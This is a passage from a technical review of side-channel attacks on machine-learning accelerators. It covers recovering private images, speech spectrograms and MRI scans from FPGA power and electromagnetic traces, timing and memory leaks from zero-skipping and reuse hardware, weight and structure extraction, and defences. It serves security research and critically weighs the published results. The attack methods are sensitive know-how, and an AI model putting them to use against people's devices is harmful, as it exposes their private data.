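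To measure how much the decoder itself loses, a comparison network was trained with the same decoder but given the spectrogram instead of the trace. It reached 90.1%, so most of the remaining errors come from extracting information from the trace. In a test on part of the accelerator, routing delay sensors did better than TDCs, reaching 70.5% from single traces compared with 60.0%.

Raw waveforms were much harder to recover. The attack reproduced the loudness of the sound over time but not its individual frequencies. Recognition reached at most 35.8%, compared with 86.1% for the originals.

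A real victim may also say words that the attacker never recorded during profiling. Reibold and colleagues repeated the training seven times, leaving out five of the 35 words each time, and then tested on all 35. Average accuracy fell to 74.4%. They take this as evidence that the attack generalises to new words, but six-sevenths of the vocabulary was still in the training set, so the average doesn't show how accurate the attack was on the missing words. If accuracy on the included words stayed at 81.0%, accuracy on the missing ones was only about 35%. That is still far better than guessing, so the network must learn something about sound in general, but it does much better on words it was trained on.

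Meyers's list of remaining practical problems includes retrained weights and differences between the profiling setup and the victim's system. *Power2Picture* reported tests of a second board and a retrained victim for digits, but the speech results do not include these tests.

### Colour photographs

Etim and colleagues targeted photographs of 224 × 224 pixels from ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 classes. Each photograph has three colour channels and 64 times as many pixels as an MNIST image. Unlike in the previous two studies, they recovered a value for each position in the image directly from the sensor readings, then applied trained networks to colour or classify the result.

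The hardware experiment was small, and its conditions favoured the attacker. The victim circuit implemented only one filter from the first layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, and Etim and colleagues used the slowed clock and amplified signal described earlier.

The sensor's memory held readings for only half an image, so the victim processed the same image twice and the researchers joined the halves. Moving the readings off the board took about 33 minutes per colour image, mostly because the connection was slow. The researchers tested five photographs for visual quality and nine for classification.

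The visual attack used each recovered value as the brightness of a pixel. If the accelerator processes red, green and blue together, this gives a greyscale picture, which the researchers coloured with a ready-made program. If it processes the colours one after another, the attacker can measure each separately and recover a colour picture directly.

For classification, they treated the recovered values as Hamming weights. They converted ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs to Hamming weights in software, multiplied the results by 31 to spread them over the usual brightness range, and trained five kinds of classifier on them. The training requires no measurements from the victim's device.

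Of the nine test photographs from ImageNet, six had very high contrast and three had very low contrast. Each high-contrast picture was recognised by at least one classifier, but no classifier recognised any of the low-contrast ones. The best classifier, ResNeXt-101, recognised four of the nine. An attacker would not know which classifier to believe, so counting a picture as recognised when any of them is right overstates the result. Most photographs have contrast between these extremes, and nine pictures give little idea of how often the attack would succeed on them.

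In a separate test without an FPGA, Etim and colleagues used software to calculate the exact Hamming weight of every pixel in all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, then gave the results to the classifiers. The classifiers' top answers were correct 58.6% to 74.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Classifiers of the same five kinds score 72.4% to 84.1% on ordinary photographs.

Hamming weights therefore preserve most of what a classifier needs, even though they reduce 256 levels to nine. But the software test assumes that the attacker has recovered every Hamming weight perfectly. ConvNeXt, which scored 74.2% in software, recognised two of the nine pictures recovered from the hardware.

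### Recovered detail and generated detail

A trained network can add detail that looks right but was never in the trace. If an attacker sees green grass in a recovered photograph, the green may come from the victim's picture or from the colouring program's guess. Etim and colleagues checked this by scoring the pictures before and after colouring.

One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

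PSNR = 20 log₁₀(1 / RMSE)

RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A higher PSNR means a smaller error. The evaluation also used structural similarity. These metrics compare the result with the full-size photograph, so the evaluation first measured how much detail resizing alone destroys. The table gives averages over the five photographs.

| Picture | PSNR | Structural similarity |
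|---|---|---|
| Original, shrunk to 222 × 222 and enlarged again | 28.25 dB | 0.781 |
| Grey picture recovered from the sensor | 14.25 dB | 0.417 |
| The same picture after colouring | 14.21 dB | 0.417 |

The colouring added no measurable accuracy and made both scores worse for three of the five photographs. Etim and colleagues conclude that the program largely invented the colours. When they measured the three colour channels separately, the colour came from the side channel. For the three photographs with substantial colour, the better of the two versions made this way beat every artificially coloured version on both scores.

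Even the directly recovered pictures are rough. Their PSNR of about 14 dB corresponds to a typical error of 19% of the full brightness range, while resizing alone causes an error of about 4%. The fifth photograph had the lowest PSNR of the set but the highest structural similarity, so the two measures can rank pictures differently.

This check is possible because the colouring is a separate step. *Power2Picture* uses a single network for everything, so it produces no intermediate picture to score. The Fashion-MNIST results still suggest that some of the detail in its images comes from training. LeNet computes on rounded pixels, so the trace cannot contain information about finer shades. Yet recognition rose from 53.0% to 65.0% when the generator was trained to produce the original, unrounded images. The generator may have learned how clothes are usually shaded and filled in that shading.

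In the speech attack, too, the diffusion model may have added typical features of speech to the spectrograms. With single traces on the ZCU104, it raised recognition from 55.9% to 62.7% but also increased the mean squared error by 15%, so the spectrograms became easier to recognise while their values moved further from the originals. Structural similarity improved slightly, from 0.73 to 0.76, which suggests that not all of the added detail was invented.

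A reconstruction can reveal a secret even if the network made up some of the detail. An attacker who only wants to know which word someone said can use a spectrogram whose finer features are guesses. Made-up detail matters more when the secret is something unusual, such as a lesion in a scan, because a network trained on typical images may remove a real lesion or add a false one.

### Comparison with the 2018 attacks

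The table sets these studies beside the two attacks by Wei and colleagues. Percentages are recognition accuracy unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Victim and input | Access | Profiling | Test inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, silhouette | Binarised network with line buffer; 28 × 28 digits | Oscilloscope on the board | None | 500 | 81.6% (3 × 3 kernel), 64.6% (5 × 5) |
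| Wei and colleagues, template | Same | Same | 300 images, same board | 200 | 89.8% (3 × 3), 79% (5 × 5) |
| *Power2Picture*, in Meyers | LeNet built with FINN; 28 × 28 digits | Sensors on the same FPGA | 60,000 images, different board | 10,000 | 96.4% (PYNQ-Z1), 55.1% (ZCU104) |
| Reibold and colleagues | Speech network built with FINN; 80 × 81 spectrograms | Sensors on the same FPGA | About 85,000 clips | About 10,000 | 81.0% (PYNQ-Z2), 62.7% (ZCU104), single traces |
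| Etim and colleagues, visual | One first-layer filter; 224 × 224 colour photographs | Sensor on the same FPGA | None on the device | 5 | Mean structural similarity 0.42 |
| Etim and colleagues, classification | Same | Same | Classifiers trained in software | 9 | 1 to 4 pictures recognised, depending on the classifier |
| Etim and colleagues, software only | No circuit | No measurement | Same classifiers | 50,000 | 58.6% to 74.2% |

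The 89.8% and 96.4% accuracies are the closest to a fair comparison, since both are for profiling attacks on MNIST. The gap is too large to be chance, but it does not show that a trained network extracts more from a trace than a table does, because Huegle and colleagues also had 200 times as many profiling images, attacked a different victim, and scored the results with a different classifier. The extra training data is a likelier reason for their higher accuracy than their much larger test set, which they suggest as a possible explanation. A larger test set makes an accuracy figure more reliable but doesn't tend to raise it.

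The comparison between the two studies reverses for pixel-level distance. Wei and colleagues report 1.65 for the template, while *Power2Picture* reports 28 to 34 on MNIST. Under the printed formula, an entirely black picture would score about 33, the average value of an MNIST pixel. The digits in *Power2Picture* closely resemble the originals, so its distances, like the 1.65, may have been calculated differently, and it is best not to compare the two studies on this measure.

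The recognition figures for speech and photographs are not directly comparable with those for digits, because choosing correctly among 35 words or 1,000 classes is harder than choosing among ten digits. Structural similarity also depends on the type of input, so the 0.80 that *Talking Traces* reached on spectrograms does not show that it recovered its inputs more faithfully than *Power2Picture*, which reached 0.62 on digits. The software-only figures do not measure leakage, and the hardware attack would approach them only if it recovered nearly every Hamming weight correctly.

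## Hardware that skips zero or repeated values outright

Unlike the line-buffer designs, some accelerators have extra circuits that detect zeros or repeated values and skip the work they would require. Dave, Baghdadi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Hardware Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Tensor Computations of ML Models* that without such circuits, an accelerator fetches zeros from memory and multiplies by them like any other value.

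Zeros are common inside a network, mainly because the ReLU function replaces every negative value with 0. On average, about 40% of the values that one layer passes to the next are zero, and in later layers the share can reach 70%. The first layer's input is the picture itself, so it contains many zeros only if much of the picture is exactly black.

| Optimisation | What the circuit compares | What it skips | What an observer can still see |
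|---|---|---|---|
| Zero gating | Each operand with 0 | Switching in the multiplier, but not the clock cycle | Lower power in that cycle |
| Zero skipping | Each operand with 0 | The multiplication and its cycle, often the memory fetch too | Shorter run time, less memory traffic |
| Frame differences | The new video frame with an earlier one | Work on unchanged areas, or most of the network | Time, energy and traffic for each frame |
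| Result reuse | A short code for each patch with the codes of earlier patches | The multiplications for a similar patch | Shorter run time |

### Gating and skipping zeros

Gating stops part of a circuit from switching for a cycle, either by stopping the clock to its registers or by keeping a multiplier's inputs fixed. *FPGA Co-Design for Efficient N:M Sparse and Quantized Model Inference* (2025) describes processing elements that each have a comparator to check whether the weight is 0. If it is, the element leaves its running total unchanged and passes the data on to its neighbours. This still takes a cycle, so zero weights don't shorten the run time.

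That design tests the weights, which are the same for every image, so the gated cycles reveal something about the network but not about the input. A comparator on the pixels would instead lower the power whenever a pixel was 0. Each cycle would still correspond to a known position in the image, so an attacker could probably use the same methods as on a line buffer.

Zero skipping removes the cycle as well. If a share ρ of the inputs is zero, *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) gives the ideal throughput as

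f_sparse = f_dense / (1 − ρ)

*SkipLane* (Saboo and Verma, 2026) describes an FPGA design in which one circuit reads each row of pixels, drops the zeros (except among the first three pixels) and attaches to each remaining pixel a count of the zeros dropped before it. The convolution engine uses this count to add each product to the correct output. In a simulation with a 128 × 128 input, the engine took 17,055 cycles with no zeros and 4,866 with 80% zeros. This is 3.5 times as fast, fairly close to the ideal of five times.

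Saboo and Verma also ran 100 MNIST digits through a first layer on a real board. An engine without skipping took 824 cycles for every digit. The skipping engine took between 327 and 559 cycles, so the slowest digit took 71% longer than the fastest. They were measuring performance and did not attempt an attack, but the run time depends on the private input and reveals roughly how much ink the digit contains. A single cycle count in that range carries less than eight bits of information, far too little to reconstruct the image. An attacker who could also see when each row finished would learn more.

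An attacker who timed only the whole layer would probably see much less variation than one who timed the engine alone, because the circuit that drops zeros still has to read all 784 pixels. Reading them takes 3.9 microseconds, while the whole layer took 4.4 microseconds on average. More zeros also do not always shorten the run time. An earlier version of the engine took 48,402 cycles with no zeros and 39,040 with 90% zeros, but 140,407 with 25%, because merging the scattered products took longer than the skipped multiplications would have. An attacker would therefore have to profile the engine before interpreting its run times.

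### Changes between video frames

For example, a fixed camera might record frames of 10 × 10 pixels. Between one frame and the next, a block of pixels near the centre, two high and four wide, changes. A 3 × 3 kernel without padding has 8 × 8 = 64 positions, so convolving the whole frame takes 64 × 9 = 576 multiplications.

Convolution is linear, so the accelerator can keep the old output and add only the effect of the changes:

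O_new = O_old + w ∗ (I_new − I_old)

Here w is the kernel and ∗ stands for convolution. The difference I_new − I_old is zero for 92 of the 100 pixels. Each of the other eight lies in nine windows, so 72 multiplications are enough. A simpler circuit could recompute every output whose window contains a changed pixel. These 24 outputs form a rectangle four high and six wide, and recomputing them takes 216 multiplications.

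| | Full convolution | Recompute affected outputs | Add the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparisons | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Multiplications | 576 | 216 | 72 |
| Cycles with nine multipliers | 64 | 24 | 8 |
| Outputs written | 64 | 24 | 24 |

The cycle counts leave out the comparisons, which take the same time for every frame.

If the circuit adds the differences, an observer who knows the design and times the frame can work out that eight pixels changed. The observer can tell little from the run time about where they are, although pixels near the border need fewer multiplications because they belong to fewer windows. If the same block were in a corner of the frame, the circuit would need 27 multiplications instead of 72.

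Memory addresses reveal much more, even if the data is encrypted. If the outputs are in external memory, the addresses of the 24 writes show the 4 × 6 rectangle, and an attacker who knows the kernel size can use it to work out the exact 2 × 4 block of changed pixels. The number of writes alone is ambiguous, since a horizontal line of six changed pixels also causes 24.

The pattern in a power trace depends on the circuit's schedule. If the circuit keeps one cycle for each window position and gates the cycles for unchanged positions, 24 of the 64 cycles are busy, and their positions in the trace outline the rectangle. If it packs the remaining work together, the trace shows a short burst of activity and the positions are harder to recover.

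Buckler, Bedoukian and colleagues (2018), in *EVA²*, argue against working with individual pixel differences. The hardware would have to store the output of every layer and still load all the weights, and a small camera movement changes nearly every pixel. Their design works on whole frames instead:

1. Compare blocks of the new frame with nearby blocks of the last key frame, which is a frame that went through the whole network, and find the best match for each.
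2. Add up the remaining mismatch over the frame.
3. If the total is high, treat the new frame as a key frame. Run the whole network and store the output of a late layer.
4. If the total is low, shift the stored output to follow the motion, and run only the layers after it.

For AlexNet, an image classifier, Buckler and colleagues reuse the stored output without shifting it. In their simulations, the original accelerator took 115.4 milliseconds and 32.2 millijoules per frame. With 11% key frames, the averages fell to 14.5 milliseconds and 4.0 millijoules, and accuracy fell from 65.1% to 64.3%. The other frames must therefore take about one to two milliseconds each.

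An observer could distinguish 115 milliseconds from two without a sensitive instrument, and so learn whether each frame had changed enough to trigger a full run. With a camera in a home, that could reveal when someone entered a room, but not who it was. Eight changed pixels would probably not trigger a full run, so this design can hide small changes that a pixel-by-pixel design would expose.

Recent accelerators apply the same idea to the successive denoising steps of diffusion models. *DRIFT* (2026) notes that the values inside such a model change little from one step to the next, and *APT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity above 0.92 between the attention maps of consecutive steps in most parts of one model. (An attention map records how strongly each part of the image influences the others.)

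*Phantom* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recomputes only the tokens (small pieces of the image) that changed significantly since the previous step and takes the rest from a cache. It reportedly achieves an average speed-up of 4.0 times and an energy saving of 5.5 times over graphics processors and earlier accelerators. *DSTAR* (2026) removes repetition within an image and between steps, for both pictures and video. *SQ-DM* (2025) sends groups of values with many zeros to one type of processing element and the rest to another.

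The secret in these systems would be the picture the user is generating, or its prompt. If the number of recomputed tokens varies with the picture, so will the run time. A design that recomputed a fixed number of tokens at every step would avoid this variation, though the memory addresses it accessed could still show which parts of the picture were changing.

### Reusing results for similar patches

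An accelerator can also reuse results within a single picture. *MERCURY* (Janfaza, Weston and colleagues, 2021) gives each patch of pixels a short code called a signature. The hardware multiplies the patch by N random kernels and keeps only the sign of each result, which produces an N-bit signature. If an earlier patch has the same signature, the hardware skips the multiplications for the new patch and uses the stored result.

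Two patches, treated as lists of numbers, form an angle θ, and each random kernel gives both the same sign with probability 1 − θ/π. The chance of a match is therefore

P = (1 − θ/π)^N

Janfaza and colleagues start with signatures of about 20 bits. At that length, patches 1° apart match 89% of the time, patches 10° apart 32%, and patches 30° apart 3%. Doubling the brightness of every pixel in a patch leaves the angle unchanged, so a match shows that two patches have a similar pattern, not that they are equally bright. Unlike in a line buffer, the patches do not have to be neighbours.

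Calculating 20 signature bits takes as much arithmetic as applying 20 ordinary kernels, so in a layer with 64 kernels the method saves work only if more than about 31% of patches match. Janfaza and colleagues found up to 75% similarity among the patches in VGG-13, an image classifier, and an average speed-up of 1.97 times across twelve networks.

The system is designed for training, so its run time would depend on the training images. Groups of processing elements with many matches finish early. In the simpler version of the design, they wait for the slowest group, which determines the total time. In the faster version, they move on to the next kernel. An observer could learn how repetitive an image is, and perhaps which parts repeat if the observer could follow each group separately.

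The leaks described here for frame-difference and result-reuse hardware are inferences from how the circuits work. Neither Buckler and colleagues nor Janfaza and colleagues measured a side channel, and no published attack appears to have recovered an input from either kind of hardware.

### From switching to time and traffic

Attackers targeting a line buffer had to detect differences of a few millivolts. Hardware that skips values removes the cycles that would have drawn little power, which shortens the whole computation. Anyone who can time the computation, possibly over a network, can then measure the total reduction. If the hardware also skips memory fetches, an attacker watching the memory bus can count transfers exactly, without the noise of a power measurement.

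Skipping values can also remove information from a power trace. The total run time does not show where the zeros were. In *SkipLane*, the three rows of a window can hold pixels from different columns, so an attacker can no longer match each cycle to a known position by counting cycles alone.

### Measured attacks on private inputs

The closest measured result for pictures comes from microcontrollers, small processors that perform one multiplication at a time. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) ran neural networks on them as ordinary software. When a pixel is 0, a zero-skipping program skips both the multiplication and the weight fetch. The researchers used a power trace to identify individual operations and how long each took, which let them distinguish zero from non-zero pixels. This recovered the shapes of MNIST digits "reasonably well", but they give no accuracy figure.

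Maji and colleagues state that the method cannot be applied to general images. An ordinary photograph has few pixels that are exactly 0, so its silhouette would be almost solid. This limit applies only to zero skipping. In the same paper, they recovered photographs exactly through other operations, such as a division whose duration and power consumption depended on the pixel value.

They also expect accelerators to be much harder to attack this way, because many processing elements work in parallel and an attacker can't easily time a single operation. They suggest that larger lookup tables and specially designed inputs might still make the attack possible.

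*FeatureBleed* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) measured only the total response time of larger processors. In its scenario, a client sends a request about a person, and the service adds a private attribute from its own records before running the network. The attribute changes how many values inside the network are zero, which changes the response time. The attack identified the correct one of ten surgical procedures 61% of the time on Intel's AMX matrix unit and 70% on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, compared with 10% for guessing. On medical scans of 11 organs and other body parts, it reached 25%, compared with 9% for guessing. The attacker's classifier also received the service's answer and the non-private inputs, so timing may not account for all of this accuracy.

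Asher and colleagues attribute the leak to zero skipping. They found that an AMX operation uses 12 nanojoules when its operands are all zeros and 15 when they are all ones. This gap is weak evidence of skipping, because zeros also cause less switching in an ordinary multiplier. The differences in run time are better evidence. Intel and NVIDIA confirmed the findings, but zero skipping is a less certain explanation for the A100, since *Event-Driven Language Models* points out that graphics processors run their threads in lockstep and cannot easily skip individual zeros.

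As a defence, Asher and colleagues suggest delaying every response until the longest possible run time has passed, which reduced performance by 7.24% on average. This hides differences in run time from a remote client. Someone measuring the processor's power use could still see when the computation stopped, because the processor is idle during the delay.

Memory accesses have revealed complete text inputs, though the skipping was done in software rather than hardware. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a language model running on an Intel processor in a confidential virtual machine, which protects its memory from the host computer's operator. The software saves work by not reading the weights of inactive neurons. The attacker controls the host and blocks access to selected memory pages, so each attempt to read one causes a fault that the attacker can see. These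 faults show which neurons are active for each token, a word or part of a word.

The attacker knows the weights of the underlying public model and, for each position, tries likely tokens until one produces the observed pattern. Observing 100 neurons in the first layer was enough to recover prompts and responses with a BLEU score above 0.95, where 1 means identical text. A hundred yes-or-no observations can distinguish far more tokens than a vocabulary contains. The attack does not carry over directly to images, because an image patch has many more possible values than a token and there is no short list of candidates to try.

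### Leaks of weights and structure

Attacks on accelerators that skip zeros have mostly targeted the network instead of its input. Maji and colleagues describe one by Hua, Zhang and Suh from 2018, which used the memory accesses of an accelerator that omits zeros from its traffic. The attacker chooses the inputs and sets all but one of them to 0. A neuron with weight w and bias b (a constant added to the total) then computes wx + b from the remaining input x, and ReLU turns the result into 0 if it is negative. The output changes between zero and non-zero at

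x = −b / w

If the bias is 108 and the weight is −3, for example, the traffic drops when the input reaches 36. An attacker who sees the drop at that input learns the ratio of bias to weight without reading either value.

Another attack, HuffDuff, uses the edge of the image to find the size of a kernel. *SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) illustrates it with a single non-zero pixel moving across a 10 × 10 image. With a 3 × 3 kernel and no padding, a pixel in a middle row lies in three windows in the first column, six in the second, and nine from the third onwards. If the accelerator transfers only non-zero outputs, the traffic rises over the first three positions and then levels off, which suggests a kernel three pixels wide. With a 5 × 5 kernel, it would level off at the fifth position. Zero weights and ReLU make the real counts less regular. Even so, *SparseLock* reports that HuffDuff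 narrows the possible structures of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to about 40 to 70. According to *NeuroPlug* (2024), the attack also uses timing.

*SparseLock* defends against these attacks by packing compressed, encrypted blocks of data into bins of 60 kilobytes. The accelerator always reads or writes a whole bin, adding dummy reads or padding if the bin is partly empty. An observer of the memory bus can therefore count the bins but not the non-zero values in each one.

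In simulation, compression alone made the accelerator 2.5 times as fast as the unprotected baseline. The complete defence made it 1.7 times as fast, so the other protections reduce the speed by about a third. The HuffDuff attack failed when Shrivastava and Sarangi tried it against the protected system. Measured by Fisher information, the traffic was within 6.8% of random data.

The statistical tests in *SparseLock* cover the network's structure, including its kernel sizes, but not the input image. A detailed image compresses less well than a plain one, so the number of bins could still vary with the input. *SparseLock* also protects only the memory and the bus and treats the accelerator chip as trusted, so it doesn't address leakage through the chip's power consumption.

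## How the accelerator's design changes the leak

The line buffer handles one window and one kernel per clock cycle. Wei and colleagues designed their method for this layout and say it does not apply directly to graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). This limit comes from their algorithm, which has to match each cycle to one position in the image. Other researchers have since extracted information about private inputs from several chips with other layouts.

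### What one power reading adds up

Many accelerators process several windows at once, several kernels at once, or both. A power reading measures only the total power of all the units, so its usefulness to an attacker depends on whether the units are working on the same pixels.

Suppose first that each of N units works on a window from a different part of the image. In one unit, a single white pixel enters a black window and flips eight register bits. Each of the other units is equally likely to flip no bits (a plain area) or 24 (a sharp black-and-white edge), so it adds 12 flips on average, with a standard deviation of 12. If the units are independent, the total number of flips from the other N − 1 has a standard deviation of 12√(N − 1).

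| Units | Average total of bit flips | White pixel's share | Typical variation from the other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 44 | 18% | 21 |
| 16 | 188 | 4.3% | 46 |
| 64 | 764 | 1.0% | 95 |

Even with only four units, the pixel's eight flips are well below the normal variation in the other three units' switching. Averaging repeated measurements of the same picture would reduce the oscilloscope's noise but not this variation, because the picture's other windows cause the same switching every time.

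If the units work on neighbouring windows, the attacker loses resolution instead. Four adjacent 3 × 3 windows cover six columns and move four columns to the right each cycle, so each reading depends on ten columns. A gap between two pen strokes then has to be ten pixels wide to produce a quiet cycle, compared with four in a line buffer. The attacker also gets about seven readings per row of an MNIST image instead of 26, which would probably leave few digits legible.

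The opposite happens when the units apply different kernels to the same window. A white pixel then causes switching in every unit at once, while a plain window causes little switching in any of them. The signal grows with the number of kernels while the oscilloscope's noise stays the same, so a silhouette should be easier to recover. A power template should be harder to use, because an attacker can measure only the kernels' combined power. Wei and colleagues could not observe either effect, since their accelerator ran its 64 kernels one after another.

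For colour images, the line-buffer design gives red, green and blue a line buffer each, and all three work on the same position in parallel. A plain background is usually constant in all three channels, so it causes little switching. At an edge, all three usually switch together, which makes the edge stand out more. But the attacker sees only their combined activity and can't tell a change in red from a change in blue.

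### Parallel multipliers and secret weights

In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) measured how parallel units affect an attack on a network's weights. Their circuit sends one input value to all its processing elements at once. Each element multiplies the value by its own weight and adds the product to a running total in a 32-bit register.

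The attacker knows the inputs and guesses the weights in one element. For each guess, they predict how many register bits will change with each input, then correlate these predictions with the measured power. The correct guess should have the highest correlation.

In simulations without measurement noise, the attack failed once about 15 elements worked in parallel. On a real FPGA, using 100,000 traces, it failed with eight elements. Brosch and colleagues conclude that measuring the power of the whole chip is not a serious threat to the weights of more parallel designs. An attacker would need an electromagnetic probe small enough to pick up emissions from only a few elements.

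This reassurance does not extend to private inputs. As the researchers added elements, the correlation for the correct guess fell but did not approach zero. For an attack on the eighth multiplication, they fitted the curve

ρ(n) = 0.482 e^(−0.507n) + 0.393

where n is the number of elements. The curve levels off at about 0.39. If the elements had switched independently, the correlation would have fallen as 1/√n, to 0.125 with 64 elements. Brosch and colleagues attribute the floor to the limited width of the registers. The shared input probably contributes too, because it makes the elements switch partly in step. The attack failed because wrong guesses matched the total power as well as the correct one did, even though the power still depended on the input.

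The FPGA measurements also suggest that inputs remain exposed. When Brosch and colleagues targeted the first multiplication, loading the next input value affected the power consumption more than the register they wanted to observe did, so they had to target a later step. An attacker might be able to use this effect to recover the inputs, but the researchers did not try such an attack.

In some other designs, such as certain systolic arrays (grids of elements that pass data to their neighbours), the elements process different inputs at the same time, so their activity acts as independent noise. An attacker trying to recover the weights can reduce this noise by measuring more inputs, but an attacker trying to recover one particular picture can't.

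### Guessing what a picture shows

An attacker who cannot separate the pixels may still be able to identify the subject of the picture. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) tested this on a commercial Xilinx accelerator on a ZCU104 board in *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks. They recorded electromagnetic traces while the accelerator processed MNIST digits, labelled each trace with its digit, and trained a classifier on 90% of the traces. The classifier identified the correct digit for 88.6% of the remaining 1,000 traces, although the traces of different digits looked alike to the eye. It needed no information about the structure of the victim's network.

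Horváth and colleagues consider recovering all the pixels less practical. The most precise methods require the network's exact weights, and if an attacker has to extract the weights first, any errors in them carry over into the guesses about pixels. The attacker also usually has only one trace per picture. Parallel processing makes it hard to count the layers in a trace from an FPGA or GPU. All five input-recovery attacks in the survey's comparison targeted ordinary processors or FPGAs, not GPUs.

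Even the shape of a kernel can be hard to determine. On the same board, a 1 × 4 kernel and a 2 × 2 kernel produced very similar traces that differed slightly in timing. On the 224 × 224 images in this test, without padding, the two kernels need 198,016 and 198,916 multiplications, a difference of less than half a percent. An attacker who assumed that all kernels are square, as most attacks do, could therefore misjudge which pixels each step involves. The attacker could probably tell the shapes apart by comparing the trace with recordings of several shapes. Horváth and colleagues distinguished a 3 × 4 kernel from a 4 × 3 one, even though both need the same number of multiplications.

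The class attack also works on photographs. Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*, used the same type of board with AMD's closed-source Vitis AI accelerator. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they identified the class from a single trace per picture 89.4% of the time when the victim ran ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Accuracy depended heavily on the victim's network. On MNIST digits, it was 92.8% with ResNet18 and 45.6% with a small fully connected network.

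Liu and colleagues chose to predict classes partly because they found *Power2Picture* hard to reproduce on data more complex than MNIST. Their own attack was robust to some changes in the measurement. After they removed and remounted the probe, accuracy on one network fell from 84.4% to 80.0%.

The reuse of equal pixels probably does not explain these results. A black image produced a visibly different trace from an ordinary one, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the accelerator may skip zeros. But a black image would also cause less switching in hardware that does not skip zeros. The attack's failure on an untrained victim network is more informative. Equal neighbouring pixels leave registers unchanged whether the weights are trained or random, so an attack that relied on them should still have worked to some extent.

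The class information more likely came from the values that trained weights produce. Two separate analyses placed the leak near the first convolution, but Liu and colleagues could not confirm which operation caused it because the accelerator's design is secret.

### Folding

A designer can also fit a network onto a smaller chip by folding it, or spreading a layer's work over more clock cycles on fewer computing units. Meyers explains that two settings control folding in FINN, the public framework used for the *Power2Picture* victim: the number of processing elements, which do the work of neurons, and the number of lanes in each element, which handle its inputs. A layer with 64 neurons and 64 inputs per neuron needs 4,096 multiplications, which take one cycle on 64 elements of 64 lanes each, or 64 cycles on eight elements of eight lanes each.

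Folding is hard to keep secret. Meyers recovered the folding settings from on-chip voltage readings with an accuracy of 98% to 100%.

Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026), in *Focus Session*, found that folded designs were harder to attack, although the dilution example suggests they should be easier because fewer operations share each reading. They built the same CIFAR-10 classifier with three levels of folding and recorded its electromagnetic emissions while it processed 10,000 images. They then trained and tuned a second classifier on 90% of the traces and tested it on the rest. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

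| Folding | Class identified correctly | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Low (most parallel) | 50.2% | 3,144 |
| Medium | 39.2% | 1,531 |
| High (least parallel) | 26.6% | 241 |

With 1,000 test traces, each accuracy could vary by about three percentage points by chance, far less than the differences between the designs. The high-folding design reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it, and it is 13 times slower than the low-folding one.

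Signal strength is probably part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues report that the traces from the high-folding design were weaker and noisier. When fewer units switch at once, they emit less, while the noise in the measuring equipment stays the same. Dilution also matters less here because the attacker only has to find some overall difference between classes, not isolate a pixel. The processing elements in a FINN layer also receive the same inputs, so extra elements can reinforce the signal instead of hiding it.

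Trace length may also matter. A slower design produces a longer trace, so the attacker's classifier has to use the same number of training images to find the relevant parts among more samples. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of signal strength.

The researchers could detect the high-folding design's emissions only at a different point on the board, so a less favourable probe position may also explain some of the drop in accuracy. They tested one network on one set of images, and did not try a larger training set, measure the whole chip's power or try to reconstruct pictures. Folding could even help an attacker who wants individual pixels, because fewer operations would overlap in each cycle.

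The same study compared four versions of the medium-folding design built from different parts of the FPGA. The attack was right 34.6% of the time when the circuit used general-purpose lookup tables for both arithmetic and storage, and 38.1% to 39.6% of the time when it used dedicated multipliers, dedicated memory blocks or both. Liu and colleagues suggest that lookup tables may leak less because they draw less power.

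This evidence is weak. The lookup-table version and the medium-folding version in the table above have the same throughput, 1,531.32 images per second, so they are probably the same design. Yet the attack scored 34.6% in one test and 39.2% in the other, a difference as large as the supposed benefit of lookup tables.

A classifier trained on one of the four versions was right only 10% to 15% of the time on the others, so changing the build did disrupt an attacker who had profiled the wrong one. The *Power2Picture* generator still worked after its victim was recompiled, but that change moved the circuits without replacing one kind of component with another. But varying the build would offer little protection against an attacker who had profiled all four versions, because a separate classifier always identified which version had produced a trace, and the attacker could then use the matching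 model.

FINN designs may leak less than the Vitis AI accelerator. With FINN's automatic settings, the attack reached 43.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.4% in the 2025 study. But the two victims ran different networks, so the hardware may not be the reason for the gap. The FINN results also do not show how much data reuse contributed.

### The Google Coral Edge TPU

Pankner and colleagues showed that a commercial TPU can leak whole pictures. Their electromagnetic attack on the Edge TPU, a low-power chip for devices outside data centres, worked across different network architectures. They first profiled the chip and used a generative network with a specially designed loss function.

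The fact that the 2018 algorithm does not fit TPUs therefore does not make them safe. As with *Power2Picture*, the recovered images are not enough to determine whether the leak comes from equal pixels, zero values or ordinary multiplications.

### Computing inside analog memory

The source of the leak is clearer in a chip that multiplies inside its memory. Such a chip stores the weights in an array, applies the inputs to the rows and adds up the products as electrical charge. Wang and colleagues recovered brain scans in simulation, even with noise equal to 20% of the maximum power signal. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues were later the first to attack a manufactured chip, which ran the convolutions of VGG-16 on a greyscale magnetic resonance image (MRI).

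The chip's array has 256 rows and holds 32 sets of weights. Each row takes in one bit per cycle, so an 8-bit pixel needs eight cycles, starting with the lowest bit. For the first layer, a 3 × 3 window of a greyscale image occupies nine rows, and the other rows receive zeros.

For each cycle, the attacker finds the largest swing in the supply current and rescales it to a value between 0 and 1. This value, aⱼ, estimates the share of pixels in the window whose bit j is 1. The brightness at that position is then

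b = Σ 2ʲ aⱼ

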